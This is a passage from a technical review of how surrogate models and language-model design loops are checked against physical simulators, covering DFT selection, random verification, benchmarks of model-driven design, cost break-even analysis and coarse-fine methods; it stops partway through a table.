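Even with a good ranking, the user must decide how many predictions to send to DFT. Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, set the threshold according to how much error may remain. Their method chooses from a pool of molecular arrangements and leaves the potential unchanged.

A small network first learns to predict the potential's error from an arrangement's geometry. The program then applies this network to n other molecules with known DFT results. For a threshold λ, let Lᵢ(λ) be the total error that would remain in molecule i if DFT replaced every prediction scoring above λ. The method caps this error at B and chooses the highest λ for which

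(ΣLᵢ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α·m

Here m is the average error per molecule without any DFT, and α is the fraction of it that the user will tolerate. The extra B allows for the next molecule's error reaching the cap. With m = 1, B = 10 and α = 0.3, 99 calibration molecules may retain a total error of at most 20. With only 19 molecules, the limit would be −4, which is impossible because errors can't be negative, so the method sends everything to DFT.

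The expected capped error of a new molecule then stays within the budget, however bad the ranking is. The proof assumes that the new molecules are exchangeable with the calibration molecules, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average, and in the worst test draw the remaining error exceeded the budget by a third.

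Ryu and colleagues compared rankings on eight combinations of dataset and potential. At α = 0.3, the average share of arrangements sent to DFT was:

| Ranking by | Sent to DFT |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 71.6% |
| Committee disagreement, weighted by a trained network | 67.5% |
| Committee disagreement | 61.9% |
| Error predicted from geometry | 57.8% |
| True error | 54.4% |

The geometry-based ranking avoids 42% of the DFT calculations. Random selection already avoids 28%, because the user has agreed to leave 30% of the error uncorrected, and even a ranking based on perfect knowledge of the errors would avoid only 46%. The method used 60% of each dataset for training and calibration. Including those calculations, it ran DFT on about 83% of the data, so it is worthwhile only if a user screens many more molecules of the same kind.

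Correcting only some of the predictions can also cause a new error. Suppose two shapes of a molecule have energies of 0 and 1, and the potential predicts 3 and 4. Both values are wrong, but their order is right. If DFT replaces only the second value, the energies become 3 and 1, and the second shape wrongly appears more stable. On one of the three datasets, partial replacement made the most stable shape harder to identify than using no DFT. Ryu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee directly to the quantity of interest, such as energy differences, but this required DFT for 79–97% of the arrangements.

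### Errors that raise no alarm

A potential's own uncertainty can be low where its error is large, for example when committee members share errors, as the three quadratics fitted to the beam did. In Ryu and colleagues' tests, committees did worst where the user's version of DFT differed from the one used for the training data, because all the members were wrong in the same way. In those cases, ranking by disagreement achieved only 14–27% of the possible improvement over random selection, compared with 82–89% for ranking by geometry.

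Another cause is misspecification, which means that no choice of parameters can reproduce all the training data. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, explain why standard Bayesian estimates ignore it. With N training cases and a mean squared misfit s(θ), the probability of the parameters θ is proportional to their prior probability times

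exp(−N·s(θ)/ε²)

where ε is the assumed noise. As N grows, this distribution narrows around the best compromise, even if the compromise fits badly. More data on beams between 1 and 2 would make the quadratic's parameters almost certain, while its error at L = 3 would stay at 3.15. In FLARE, a poor fit may also raise the fitted noise level. Since the threshold is a multiple of that noise, DFT calls would then become rarer.

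For each training case, Perez and colleagues instead find the best parameters that match it exactly, and use the spread of these parameters as the uncertainty. The resulting ranges contained the DFT value for every tungsten property they tested. But because the spread comes from misfit on the training data, it may not cover physics absent from those data.

The simulation may also never reach the arrangements where the model's uncertainty would trigger a DFT calculation. Chepkasov and colleagues describe tests on 112 materials in which potentials had very small average errors but got rare events qualitatively wrong for about 9% of the materials. In copper iodide, the potential had not learned that a certain defect forms spontaneously. A simulation with that potential would not produce the defect, so it would not trigger a DFT calculation there. Pushing simulations towards uncertain arrangements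 can help. For a proton transfer in acetylacetone, a small organic molecule, this produced 90 transfers in half a nanosecond at a temperature where an ordinary simulation produced none.

### Checking some confident steps at random

As with a residual alarm, only checks on unflagged predictions can show how many errors an uncertainty threshold misses. *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (Kang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the program accepts a predicted force and then, with probability p, checks it against DFT regardless of the uncertainty.

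Suppose the program checks each accepted step independently with probability p. If V accepted steps have force errors above the limit, the chance that it checks none of them is (1 − p)ⱽ. With p = 0.05, this chance falls below 5% once V reaches 59. After 1,200 accepted steps and about 60 checks without a detected error, the user can be 95% confident that at most 58 steps, or 4.8%, exceeded the limit. This holds even if the steps are correlated or the potential changes during the run, because only the choice of which steps to check has to be random.

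The number of checks needed depends on the error rate the user wants to rule out, and hardly at all on the length of the run. Showing that fewer than 1% of steps exceed the limit takes about 300 checks, with no step found over the limit. Fifty such checks, the number of additional calculations in the lithium run, would show only that the rate is below about 6%.

These checks also help calibrate the uncertainty signal that triggers a DFT calculation. Kang and colleagues compared rules for when to run DFT on 302 arrangements from a simulation of one water molecule, with a force-error limit of 0.25 eV/Å. The calibrated rule multiplied the committee's disagreement by a factor based on earlier ratios of error to disagreement.

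| Rule for calling DFT | DFT calls | Accepted forces over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated disagreement | 75 | 0 of 227 |
| Every fourth step | 76 | 21 of 226 |
| Raw disagreement, ordinary threshold | 72 | 70 of 230 |
| Raw disagreement, strict threshold | 112 | 0 of 190 |

With the ordinary threshold, using raw disagreement to decide when to order quantum calculations worked much worse than ordering them on a regular schedule. After calibration, disagreement worked better than the schedule with about the same number of calculations. The test used a single short trajectory of three atoms, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other systems.

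Random checks also add ordinary cases to a training set that otherwise consists mostly of unusual ones. Chepkasov and colleagues cite at least one case where random selection produced a better potential than selection by uncertainty.

Neither kind of check can rule out a large error at a step that DFT did not examine. Kang and colleagues prove this by adding a smooth bump to the true energy around one unchecked arrangement. The bump is zero at every checked arrangement, so all the DFT results stay the same, but the force at the unchecked one can take any value. Limiting the possible error at unchecked steps therefore requires an assumption about how quickly the error can change as the atoms move. A low overall error rate is also weak evidence that the model is accurate during a short event. If the event lasts 100 steps out of a million, random checks at a rate of 5% would examine only about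 five of them. The user should therefore run DFT on arrangements along the event's path, even where the reported uncertainty is low.

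## Feeding simulation results to language models that design

On-the-fly learning stores each DFT result in the potential's weights. A language model can use a simulation result without retraining, because a program can add the result to the text the model receives before its next attempt. The loop has four steps:

1. The model receives a task and writes a design, often as a short program that draws the part. In some systems it also writes the script that sets up the simulation.
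2. A solver computes how the design behaves.
3. A program returns the outcome as an error message, a few numbers, a written summary or an image.
4. The model receives the task again, together with its earlier attempts and their results, and writes a new version. This repeats until a design passes or the budget runs out.

The weights stay fixed throughout, so nothing carries over to the next task unless the system saves a record and supplies it again.

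A language model can use general knowledge of physics to correct a design. In the beam example, a beam of length 3.15 sank by 31.24 against a limit of 27. If the model receives the measured deflection, it can apply the rule that deflection grows with the cube of length, calculate a new length of 3.15 × (27/31.24)^(1/3) = 3.00, and finish in one step. If it receives only the word "fail", it has to guess how much to shorten the beam. The rescaled surrogate took four simulator runs to come within 0.1% of the limit.

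Mind's Eye (2022) was an early form of the loop, though it answered physics questions and did not design anything. According to *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026), it turned a question into simulation code, ran the code in the MuJoCo physics engine and added the output to the language model's input. It ran the simulator only once per question, so the model could not follow up on a surprising result. PhysMent is a benchmark that allows many simulator calls per problem. Models get 26 tools for pushing objects, advancing time and taking measurements, and use them on 105 mechanics problems, such as finding out which sphere is hollow. The seven models tested solved between 25% and 67% of the problems. Chan and colleagues attribute the failures to premature answers, inefficient exploration and inconsistent use of the simulator's output, more than to gaps in the models' knowledge of physics.

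### Mechanical parts under load

Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, built a design loop for mechanical parts. Each task is a load case, a file that gives the space the part may occupy, the places where it is fixed and the forces on it. They wrote 20 load cases with mechanical engineers and varied the size and force of each to make 500 tasks. The part's safety factor, which is the stress at which the aluminium yields divided by the highest stress in the part, must be between 2 and 5. A lower value means the part is too weak, and a higher one means it wastes material.

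Four agents, all running on the same language model, design a part together. One plans the part, and another writes Python code that draws it. A third inspects images of the result and checks that the part is in one piece and inside the permitted space. The fourth runs a finite-element analysis and reports the safety factor and where stress is concentrated. The planner then revises the plan. Berger and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, with at most ten iterations per task. A valid design took 2.5 to 6 iterations on average, depending on the model. Each iteration took about 29 seconds and cost between 2 and 20 cents.

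Switching off the physical checks and keeping the visual ones lowered the share of designs in the target range from 59.0% (49 of 83) to 22.2% (6 of 27). Most of the designs outside the range were too strong, probably because a thick part looks safe and a picture of its shape does not show the stress inside.

Topology optimisation can solve the same tasks by removing material from a block wherever it carries little load. Berger and colleagues report that it takes 18.6 seconds, compared with 28.7 seconds for their system, but they also give 28.7 seconds as the time for a single iteration. At 2.5 to 6 iterations per part, their system would take about 70 to 170 seconds. The language model's advantage is therefore that it produces a drawing an engineer can edit, while topology optimisation produces a mesh that someone usually has to redraw.

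### Good first drafts, failed loops

Nanophotonic devices control light with structures smaller than its wavelength. A written request for such a device leaves out much of what a solver needs, so the language model has to supply the geometry, materials, illumination and range of values to try. *HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this before any simulation, and then how often they succeed with feedback.

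For the first test, they used 20 designs from their own laboratory, with reference specifications written by people. They altered some requirements to make 80 test pairs, so that a model could not succeed by reproducing a familiar design. Six models scored between 93% and 98%, averaged over layout, numbers, materials and the settings for parameter sweeps.

The second test added 21 tasks based on published devices and 11 open-ended ones. Each of five models had one run per task, with up to five iterations and one hour. Zhang and colleagues also varied the model's freedom. In the fixed workflow, a program dictates the steps and the model fills in a structured specification. An autonomous agent organises its own work, and either uses the same specification or writes its own simulation code. The table shows success rates for three of the models, averaged over the three groups of tasks:

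| Model | Fixed workflow | Agent with the same specification | Agent writing its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 11.6% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.4% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.1% | 68.9% | 79.8% |

The gap between first drafts and final success is smaller than it looks, because the first test scores individual fields and the second scores whole designs. If a specification has 20 independent fields and each is right 95% of the time, only 36% of specifications have no errors. The first test also covers only the laboratory tasks, which were the easiest group for nearly every model.

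Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 90% of those tasks in the fixed workflow but only 30% as an agent with the same specification. Its knowledge of optics was the same in both cases, so most of the drop must have come from trouble managing the loop.

The failed runs support this, since most ended without a result the model could use to improve the design. Of 348 failed runs, only 49 ended mainly because the design missed its target. Another 96 ran out of time or never completed their evaluation, 63 ended in simulator errors, 55 gave missing or invalid results, and 51 had faulty code or files. In the remaining 34, the model had set up the simulation or the parameter sweep wrongly.

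### Scenes that have to stay standing

*A Task-Driven Simulation Generation Platform for Embodied Learning and Evaluation* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) describes EmbodiedStudio, a system that builds virtual scenes where robots can practise tasks such as putting pens in a drawer. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol writes the scene as code, runs it in a simulator and revises it using rendered images and physical measurements. A second agent, which cannot edit the scene, must approve it before delivery.

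Zhao and Yang tested the system on 50 requests, from single tabletops to several rooms. Their physical stability score is the percentage of movable objects that stay in place during five seconds of simulated gravity. An object fails if it shifts more than 1 to 2 centimetres, depending on its size, or turns more than about 6 degrees.

| Version | Physical stability | Match with the request |
|---|---|---|
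| Full system | 79.8 | 97.6 |
| Without simulation feedback | 60.4 | 96.9 |
| Without the independent reviewer | 59.4 | 98.0 |

Without simulation feedback, the agent still put the right objects in the scene, but more of them slid or fell. Removing the reviewer did just as much harm, even though the agent that built the scene still received every simulation result. Zhao and Yang did not test a version with neither the feedback nor the reviewer, so the 19-point drop cannot be attributed to the simulator alone. One explanation is that an agent that treats its scene as finished mostly disregards measurements showing otherwise, and the reviewer makes it respond. This would fit the inconsistent use of simulator output in PhysMent.

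### One fibre, followed through the loop

A photonic crystal fibre confines light with a pattern of air holes or thin glass tubes. In *PCFBench*, Chen, Shu and Ren (2026) tested 41 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on tasks involving these fibres. They also simulated the changes that models proposed for 20 fibres, and they report one case, a hollow fibre, in enough detail to follow.

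Ten glass tubes surround the fibre's core, each with a wall 0.366 micrometres thick. At a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, the fibre loses 0.0224 decibels per metre through leakage. The models received these values with the other dimensions, and had to change one dimension to reduce the loss. Three of the answers were:

| Model | Proposed wall thickness | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.500 µm | A thicker wall improves the structure and confines the light better |
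| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.280 µm | A thinner wall reflects light back into the core more strongly |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.566 µm | A thicker wall strengthens the same reflection |

All three chose the same dimension but disagreed about which direction to change it, and each gave a plausible reason. Chen and colleagues then applied each proposal to the original fibre and ran the solver again. Nine of the 11 systems reduced the loss, mostly by changing the wall thickness. Six reduced it by 84 to 97 decibels, and three brought it to a numerical zero. A reduction of 97 decibels is a factor of about five billion, which leaves a loss near 5 × 10⁻¹² decibels per metre. A loop that judged designs only by whether the loss fell would accept that design after one revision.

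An engineer should check it further. Light escapes most easily through a wall of thickness

t = mλ/(2√(n² − 1)), for m = 1, 2, 3, …

where λ is the wavelength and n the refractive index of the glass. With n = 1.444, the first such thickness is 0.744 micrometres. Leakage should be lowest about halfway to it, at 0.372, which is almost exactly where the wall already was. It is therefore surprising that moving away from this value reduced the loss so much. Chen and colleagues describe losses of around 10⁻¹² decibels per metre as close to the simulator's floor, so the result may partly reflect the limits of the calculation. Repeating it on a finer grid would help to show whether the improvement is real.

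### Misread physics and misread images

A well-argued proposal failed on a second fibre, which has nested tubes with walls 1.0745 micrometres thick and loses 10.3 decibels per metre. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed thinning the walls to 0.78 micrometres to reach the thickness that reflects light best. By the formula above, 0.78 is close to the thickness at which light escapes most easily, and the nearest favourable value is about 1.12, close to the original thickness. The model seems to have confused the two conditions. Every system's proposal for this fibre increased the loss, by factors of 200 to 1,000, and a single simulation was enough to show it.

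Models can also misread simulation results, especially images. When Chen and colleagues asked models to compare a fibre's loss at two wavelengths, using images of its structure and of the light inside it, GPT-4o was right 24% of the time and GPT-5 74%. Such errors affect later decisions. In a four-stage system based on GPT-4o-mini, the final design change went in the wrong direction 68.5% of the time when the first stage misidentified the type of fibre, compared with 26.5% when it identified the type correctly. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so current error rates may be lower.

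GPT-4o-mini identified only 13% of the fibre types but had the highest score, 80%, on a task called closed-loop improvement, which involves no simulation despite its name. A proposal succeeds if it changes the value by 2% to 50% in a direction that agrees with expert rules. A model that usually suggests the most common correct change could therefore score well without understanding the image. Consistent with this, adding eight worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's identification rate to 29% but left its design score at 80%.

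### Simulation set-ups written by the model

A more serious error can occur when the model writes the simulation as well as the design. Suppose it writes the script for the beam example but clamps both ends instead of one and hangs the weight in the middle. The computed deflection becomes L³/64 instead of L³. A beam of length 12 then appears to meet the limit of 27, although it would sink by 1,728. The solver returns no error message because it has correctly solved the problem in the script, which has the wrong supports and load.

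The 34 set-up failures in HALO probably understate this problem. None of them came from agents that wrote their own code, but this is weak evidence that such agents make fewer set-up errors, because Zhang and colleagues gave each failed run only one label and many of these runs had already failed from code or file errors. More importantly, the same language model that designs the device also writes the script that decides whether it succeeded. If both contain the same misunderstanding, the run counts as a success. Optics experts provided some protection against this by checking whether the written explanations of the results were consistent with the goals and the numbers.

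Zhao and Yang measured errors in EmbodiedStudio's model-written tests. For each task, the system writes a program that checks whether a robot has completed it. Zhao and Yang ran these programs on 40 attempts known to have succeeded and 80 known to have failed. The programs rejected 14 of the successes, seven of those because the limits on leftover movement were too strict. They returned a result for 79 of the failures and accepted none of them. The programs from GenSim, an earlier system, accepted 14 of the 68 failures for which they returned a result.

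Berger and colleagues avoid much of this risk by fixing the supports and forces in the load case, so the model controls only the shape. Someone then has to write the load case correctly, which is part of the work HALO is meant to automate. When the model must write the set-up, a program can first test that set-up on a problem with a known answer. The script with two clamps would fail this test on any beam whose deflection the engineer already knows.

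### Repeated edits without progress

Feedback does not ensure that each version is better than the last. Berger and colleagues found that results tended to become less stable with more iterations, and suggest looking for ways to detect when a design is beyond repair. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the ten-iteration limit in 16.3% of runs.

A model can get stuck when an improvement requires coordinated changes to more than one dimension. This was the case for several fibres, where changing any one dimension alone made the loss worse. Allowing two changes at once altered the number of improved fibres by at most one in 20 for any system, so the models also had trouble finding the right combination. Other fibres had almost no room for improvement because they were already near the simulator's floor. A loop should therefore keep the best design so far and stop after several rounds without progress.

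Zhang and colleagues tried giving an agent records of earlier failures. They chose 16 tasks that the agent had solved only after its first attempt. With records of three similar failures, it solved 10 of them at the first attempt, and the average number of iterations fell from 2.44 to 1.44. But because they chose only tasks where the first attempt had failed, the agent might also have solved some of them immediately in a second run without records. They did not include such a run, so the benefit of the records is uncertain.

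### Feedback compared with more attempts

A feedback loop gives the model more information and also more chances to succeed. To separate these effects, a study has to compare the loop with the same number of attempts made without feedback.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Equal number of attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | Physical and visual checks, or visual checks alone | 59.0% or 22.2% in the target range | No |
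| Zhao and Yang | With or without simulation feedback | Stability of 79.8 or 60.4 | Equal budgets, but the number of revisions could differ |
| Chen and colleagues | Three rounds of feedback or one proposal | 2 to 5 more fibres improved out of 20 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No version without simulation | – | – |

In Berger and colleagues' test, more attempts could explain the whole difference between runs with and without physical checks. If each draft has a 22.2% chance of falling in the target range, the best-of-N formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of four drafts will. The runs with physical checks reached 59%, and valid designs took 2.5 to 6 iterations on average. Those runs continued until the safety factor was in range, while the other runs had no such stopping rule. Still, drafts from one model are unlikely to be independent, so four would probably do worse than 63%.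 Berger and colleagues also show that the safety factor usually started too high and moved towards the target over successive iterations, which repeated guessing would not produce.

Zhao and Yang come closest to a controlled comparison. The versions with and without feedback had the same budget, so a larger budget cannot explain the difference in stability. But the version without feedback could not use the simulator to choose among its own attempts, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of explaining a failure from the benefit of detecting it.

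A better test would give every method the same number of drafts and simulator runs. The first method, best-of-N selection, would generate all its drafts without feedback and keep the one that performed best in the simulator. The second would receive only a pass or fail for each draft, and the third would receive the full results. If the first method did as well as the third, best-of-N selection would be enough.

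## When the simulator is too expensive

People usually train a surrogate because their simulator is slow. If every prediction needs a simulator run to check it, the surrogate saves no time. An engineer whose solver takes a day per run therefore has to decide which predictions to check, and whether the surrogate is still worth using once the checking time is included.

### When a check is worth running

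A check is worthwhile if

p · d · L > C

where p is the probability of a serious error in the prediction, d the chance that the check reveals it, L the loss this would avoid, and C the cost of the check. If p is 10%, d is 90% and the loss equals 100 hours of simulator time, the product is 9, so the engineer should spend up to 9 hours on the check. A 12-hour run would make sense only if the loss exceeded 133 hours or the probability of an error exceeded 13%. With a check that never misses and a loss of N runs, the rule becomes the 1/N threshold for acting on a residual alarm.

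Under this rule, the finalists are the designs most worth checking. An error in a design that the engineer is about to discard usually does little harm, so L is small for most candidates and large for the few that someone may build. The finalists also have a higher p than average, because a search tends to pick designs that the surrogate overrates. Screening 10,000 layouts with a surrogate and simulating the best 20 takes 0.2% of the simulator runs needed to check them all. However, this misses good designs that the surrogate ranks too low. Simulating a few lower-ranked layouts gives some idea of how often this happens.

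Training physical rules into the model, as STABLE does, lowers p and so reduces how much computation is worth using on each check. Distribution shift raises p, so an estimate of p from familiar cases will be too low. The same problem arises with a residual alarm. The rule also leaves out the benefit that each simulator run can become new training data.

### Adding up data, training and checks

Let c be the time for one run of the full solver. Suppose that the training data took n runs, training took a time T, each prediction takes a time q, and the engineer checks a share φ of the predictions with the full solver. For N predictions, the total is

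n·c + T + N·(q + φ·c)

The alternative is to solve all N cases with a solver just accurate enough to match the surrogate, at a time c′ per run. The surrogate breaks even at

N* = (n·c + T) / (c′ − q − φ·c)

If there are no checks, the solver is the one that made the training data, and predictions take almost no time, the break-even count reduces to n + T/c, as in *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026). The surrogate must then make more predictions than it had training examples before it saves any time. This count leaves out the time spent on models that developers tried and abandoned.

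Take 1,000 training runs, training that lasts as long as another 200, and negligible prediction time:

| Share of predictions checked | Break-even against the full solver | Break-even against a coarser solver, 20 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| 2% | 1,224 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 1,333 | never |
| 50% | 2,400 | never |

The right-hand column applies when the surrogate is only as accurate as the coarser solver. Checking a tenth of its predictions with the full solver then takes twice as long as running the coarser solver on every case, although the checked cases get more accurate answers. Even compared with running the full solver on every case, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/φ, the same limit as for a network that alternates with a solver.

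Published break-even points are often high. *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025), a study of contact between rough surfaces, reports a break-even point of about 15,893 simulations. Tuning, training and using the model took only as long as about 14 solver runs, so almost all of the time went into generating training data.

Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, compared learned models with the solver setting that needed the least compute to match their error, running both on the same hardware. On simple periodic flows and reactions, some models needed hundreds of thousands of predictions to break even with the solver. The number fell as the problems got harder, for example with more dimensions, longer rollouts or more turbulent flow.

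A finer grid alone can raise the number of predictions a neural operator must make to break even with a solver. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, trained a neural operator on 1,000 examples of fluid seeping through rock. Its break-even point rose from about 30,000 predictions on a 64 × 64 grid to 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The network took longer on the finer grid, but the training data limited its accuracy, so a solver could still match it on a coarse grid.

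The case for a surrogate is therefore strongest when the solver is slow and many similar queries are expected. Each check against the solver also takes longest then, so choosing the checks well matters more.

### Speed claims and the choice of solver

A surrogate can look fast because it is compared with a poorly chosen solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method on a fluid problem. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. They also found signs that negative results often go unreported, so published results probably overstate surrogates' advantage further.

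Speed-ups also look larger when they leave out the time spent on data and training. Huang and colleagues calculate that, for the main application in the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, a 440-fold speed-up per prediction falls to about 1.5-fold for the whole task when that time is included.

*How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) proposes a procedure for finding where a speed claim is exaggerated. The procedure starts with the published speed ratio, reruns the classical code locally, then improves the implementation, and finally requires equal quality from both methods. The change in the ratio at each step shows how much of the claimed advantage that step accounts for.

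Huang and Stuart gave neural operators a more favourable test by ignoring the cost of data and training altogether. They compared only the time per answer, against solvers suited to each problem:

| Problem | Solver | Result at the surrogate's accuracy | Where only the solver was accurate enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seepage through rock | Multigrid | Surrogate slightly faster on CPUs, and about ten times faster again on a GPU | Errors below about 0.5% |
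| Two-dimensional flow over 30 time units | Fourier pseudospectral | Surrogate about ten times faster | Errors well below about 1% |
| Pressure on a vehicle's surface | OpenFOAM | Surrogate much faster | Errors below about 12% |

The networks are faster than the solvers for different reasons. For seepage, multigrid does far less arithmetic than the network, but GPUs handle the network's large matrix operations very efficiently. Huang and Stuart ran multigrid on a single processor core, so part of the network's speed advantage comes from the hardware. In the flow problem, they ran both methods on a GPU, and the network was faster because it took one long time step in place of many short ones that the solver must take in sequence. The vehicle network is faster mainly because it predicts only the surface pressure.

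### A good average with a long tail

The vehicle network's average error was between 12.0% and 13.5%, depending on how finely the program sampled the surface. A few cars had much larger errors, and the largest was for a fairly tall vehicle with strong pressure changes over the hood. If a design search selected such a car, a user relying on the average would underestimate the error.

Huang and Stuart's solver timings show what a check would involve. Multiplying each running time by the number of processor cores gives:

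| OpenFOAM run, average of six cars | Mesh cells | Core-hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 22.4 million | 458 | – |
| Same mesh, fewer iterations | 22.4 million | 132 | 12.1% |
| Medium mesh | 3.0 million | 8.2 | 18.2% |
| Small mesh | 0.44 million | 0.6 | 25.9% |

The 12.1% is not strictly comparable with the network's error. That run used the same mesh as its reference, so its error comes only from stopping early, whereas Huang and Stuart scored the network against simulations from a public dataset.

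Checking 1,000 candidate cars at the reference setting would take 458,000 core-hours, compared with 8,200 on the medium mesh. The medium run is less accurate than the network on average, but it can still identify the network's worst predictions. If the medium run's error on a particular car is 18% and its result differs from the network's by 50%, the network must be off by at least 32%. A difference of 25% would show only that the network is off by at least 7%, which is less than its usual error.

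### A coarse run before a fine one

A coarse check also changes the value of a later fine one. In the example with a 10% chance of error and a loss of 100 hours, suppose the engineer runs a quick check first and the design passes. If the quick check never rejects a good design, the remaining chance of an error is

0.1 · (1 − d) / (1 − 0.1 · d)

where d is now the quick check's detection rate. A fine run that catches 90% of the remaining errors is then worth:

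| Errors the quick check detects | Chance of an error after a pass | Time worth spending on a fine run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.0 hours |
| 20% | 8.2% | 7.3 hours |
| 50% | 5.3% | 4.7 hours |
| 80% | 2.2% | 2.0 hours |

If the fine solver takes five hours, a quick check that detects half of the errors is enough to make the fine run not worth running for designs that pass. If the loss were 1,000 hours, a fine run of up to 47 hours would be worthwhile even for those designs.

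### Space mapping

Besides screening designs, a coarse model can take over most of the search while a few fine runs correct it. John Bandler introduced this method, space mapping, in 1993, and engineers have since used it for microwave filters, antennas and car crashworthiness. The coarse model can be a simplified solver or a learned surrogate. The method works as follows:

1. Optimise the design with the coarse model. Call the result z*.
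2. Run the fine simulator on the current design x, starting with x = z*.
3. Find the coarse design z whose coarse result matches the fine result at x. This alignment step, known as parameter extraction, needs only coarse runs.
4. Move to x − (z − z*) and return to step 2, unless the fine result already meets the target.

Suppose the coarse model of the clamped beam gives a deflection of L³, and the fine simulator gives L³ + 0.05L⁴. The extra term is the sag from the beam's own weight, which the coarse model leaves out. If the deflection limit is 27, the coarse model gives a length of 3. The fine simulator returns a deflection of 31.05 at that length, which the coarse model reaches only at 3.143. The real beam therefore behaves like a coarse beam that is 0.143 longer, so the method shortens it by 0.143.

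| Fine run | Length | Fine deflection | Coarse length with the same deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 31.05 | 3.143 |
| 2 | 2.857 | 26.65 | 2.987 |
| 3 | 2.870 | 27.03 | 3.001 |

The second beam already passes, and the third is within about 0.1% of the limit. With many dimensions, each alignment may take hundreds of coarse runs, and most algorithms multiply the correction in step 4 by a matrix that they update after every fine run.

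Space mapping fails if no coarse design behaves like the fine one. For example, a formula that covers only bending cannot reproduce buckling. Several coarse designs may also match the same fine result, and choosing the wrong one can send the next step in a bad direction. The fine run in step 2 reveals a bad step, but only after the engineer has spent the time to run it.

### A coarse solver inside the model

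Some coarse solvers are too inaccurate to check a learned model but still useful as part of one. *Physics-enhanced deep surrogates for PDEs* (Pestourie, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of this kind, called PEDS. One test was to predict how light passes through a small glass block with ten layers of air holes. The fine solver used 40 pixels per wavelength. A coarse solver with 10 pixels per wavelength was about 100 times faster, but its error was 124%.

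PEDS leaves the coarse solver unchanged and alters its input. A network turns the hole widths p into a coarse grid of material values, and the program mixes this grid with a blurred version of the real structure:

prediction = coarse solver( w · network(p) + (1 − w) · blurred structure(p) )

Training adjusts the network and the weight w until the result matches the fine solver's, using the adjoint method to pass gradients back through the coarse solver. The network thus learns which false structure makes the coarse solver produce the right answer. The coarse solver's output is the final prediction, so it keeps properties such as conservation of energy.

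The table compares errors on held-out cases. The first four rows predict the flux through a plate with 16 or 25 holes:

| Problem | Coarse solver alone | Network alone, about 1,000 examples | Network alone, about 100,000 examples | PEDS, about 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 16 holes | 13.5% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Diffusion, 25 holes | 8.5% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Reaction and diffusion, 16 holes | 38.1% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
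| Reaction and diffusion, 25 holes | 36.7% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Light through glass | 124% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the first four rows, the plain network was less accurate than PEDS even with 100 times more data. This supports the claim that PEDS needs only a hundredth as much data on those problems, although its gain in accuracy for simple diffusion was small. For light, the plain network reached 19% error with about 10,000 examples, but PEDS had the advantage of active learning, selecting training examples where its uncertainty was highest. When the plain network used active learning too, PEDS needed about an eighth as much data to reach 20% error.

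A PEDS prediction for light took 5 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for the plain network and about a second for the fine solver. The extra time hardly matters if the training data take long to generate. In three dimensions, the fine solver took 2,462 seconds per run, so 1,000 examples would take about a month on one machine and 100,000 would take nearly eight years. But Pestourie and colleagues measured accuracy only in two dimensions.

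The coarse solver must be able to produce every value that the fine solver can return. If its deflections never exceeded 20, no input from the network could make it predict 27. Otherwise, it can leave out much of the physics. In the reaction problem, it ignored the reaction completely. *Physics Enhanced Deep Surrogates for the Phonon Boltzmann Transport Equation* (2025) uses an ordinary heat-conduction solver in the same way, to approximate a more detailed model of heat carried by vibrations in a material.

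As in the solver-in-the-loop system, the solver in PEDS produces the prediction rather than checking it. If the network generates the wrong structure, the result will satisfy the coarse equations but still be wrong for the real design. PEDS needs fewer fine simulations for training, but its final candidate designs need checking like those of any other surrogate.

### Learned models as checkers

The fastest alternative is to check the output with another learned model. *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* (de Campos, Drygala and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for airfoils. An inverse model proposes a shape for a requested lift, drag and pitching moment, and a second model, a Transolver, predicts the air flow around it so the user can see how the design works. The prediction takes 415 milliseconds on a GPU, compared with about two minutes for a flow simulation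 on one processor core.

On held-out airfoils, the predicted velocity along the flow was off by 4.8%, and the pictures looked broadly right. But the lift calculated from the predicted fields was off by 40% on average, and the drag by 121%. Cases with lift or drag close to zero may inflate these averages, but the network was also least accurate near the surface, where the forces act. A user who judged an airfoil by the picture could easily accept one with far too much drag.

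De Campos and colleagues scored the proposed shapes with three other networks, which predict lift, drag and moment directly. They also tried keeping the best of ten proposals according to the inverse model's own uncertainty. The table gives typical errors, as root-mean-square values:

| | Lift | Drag | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
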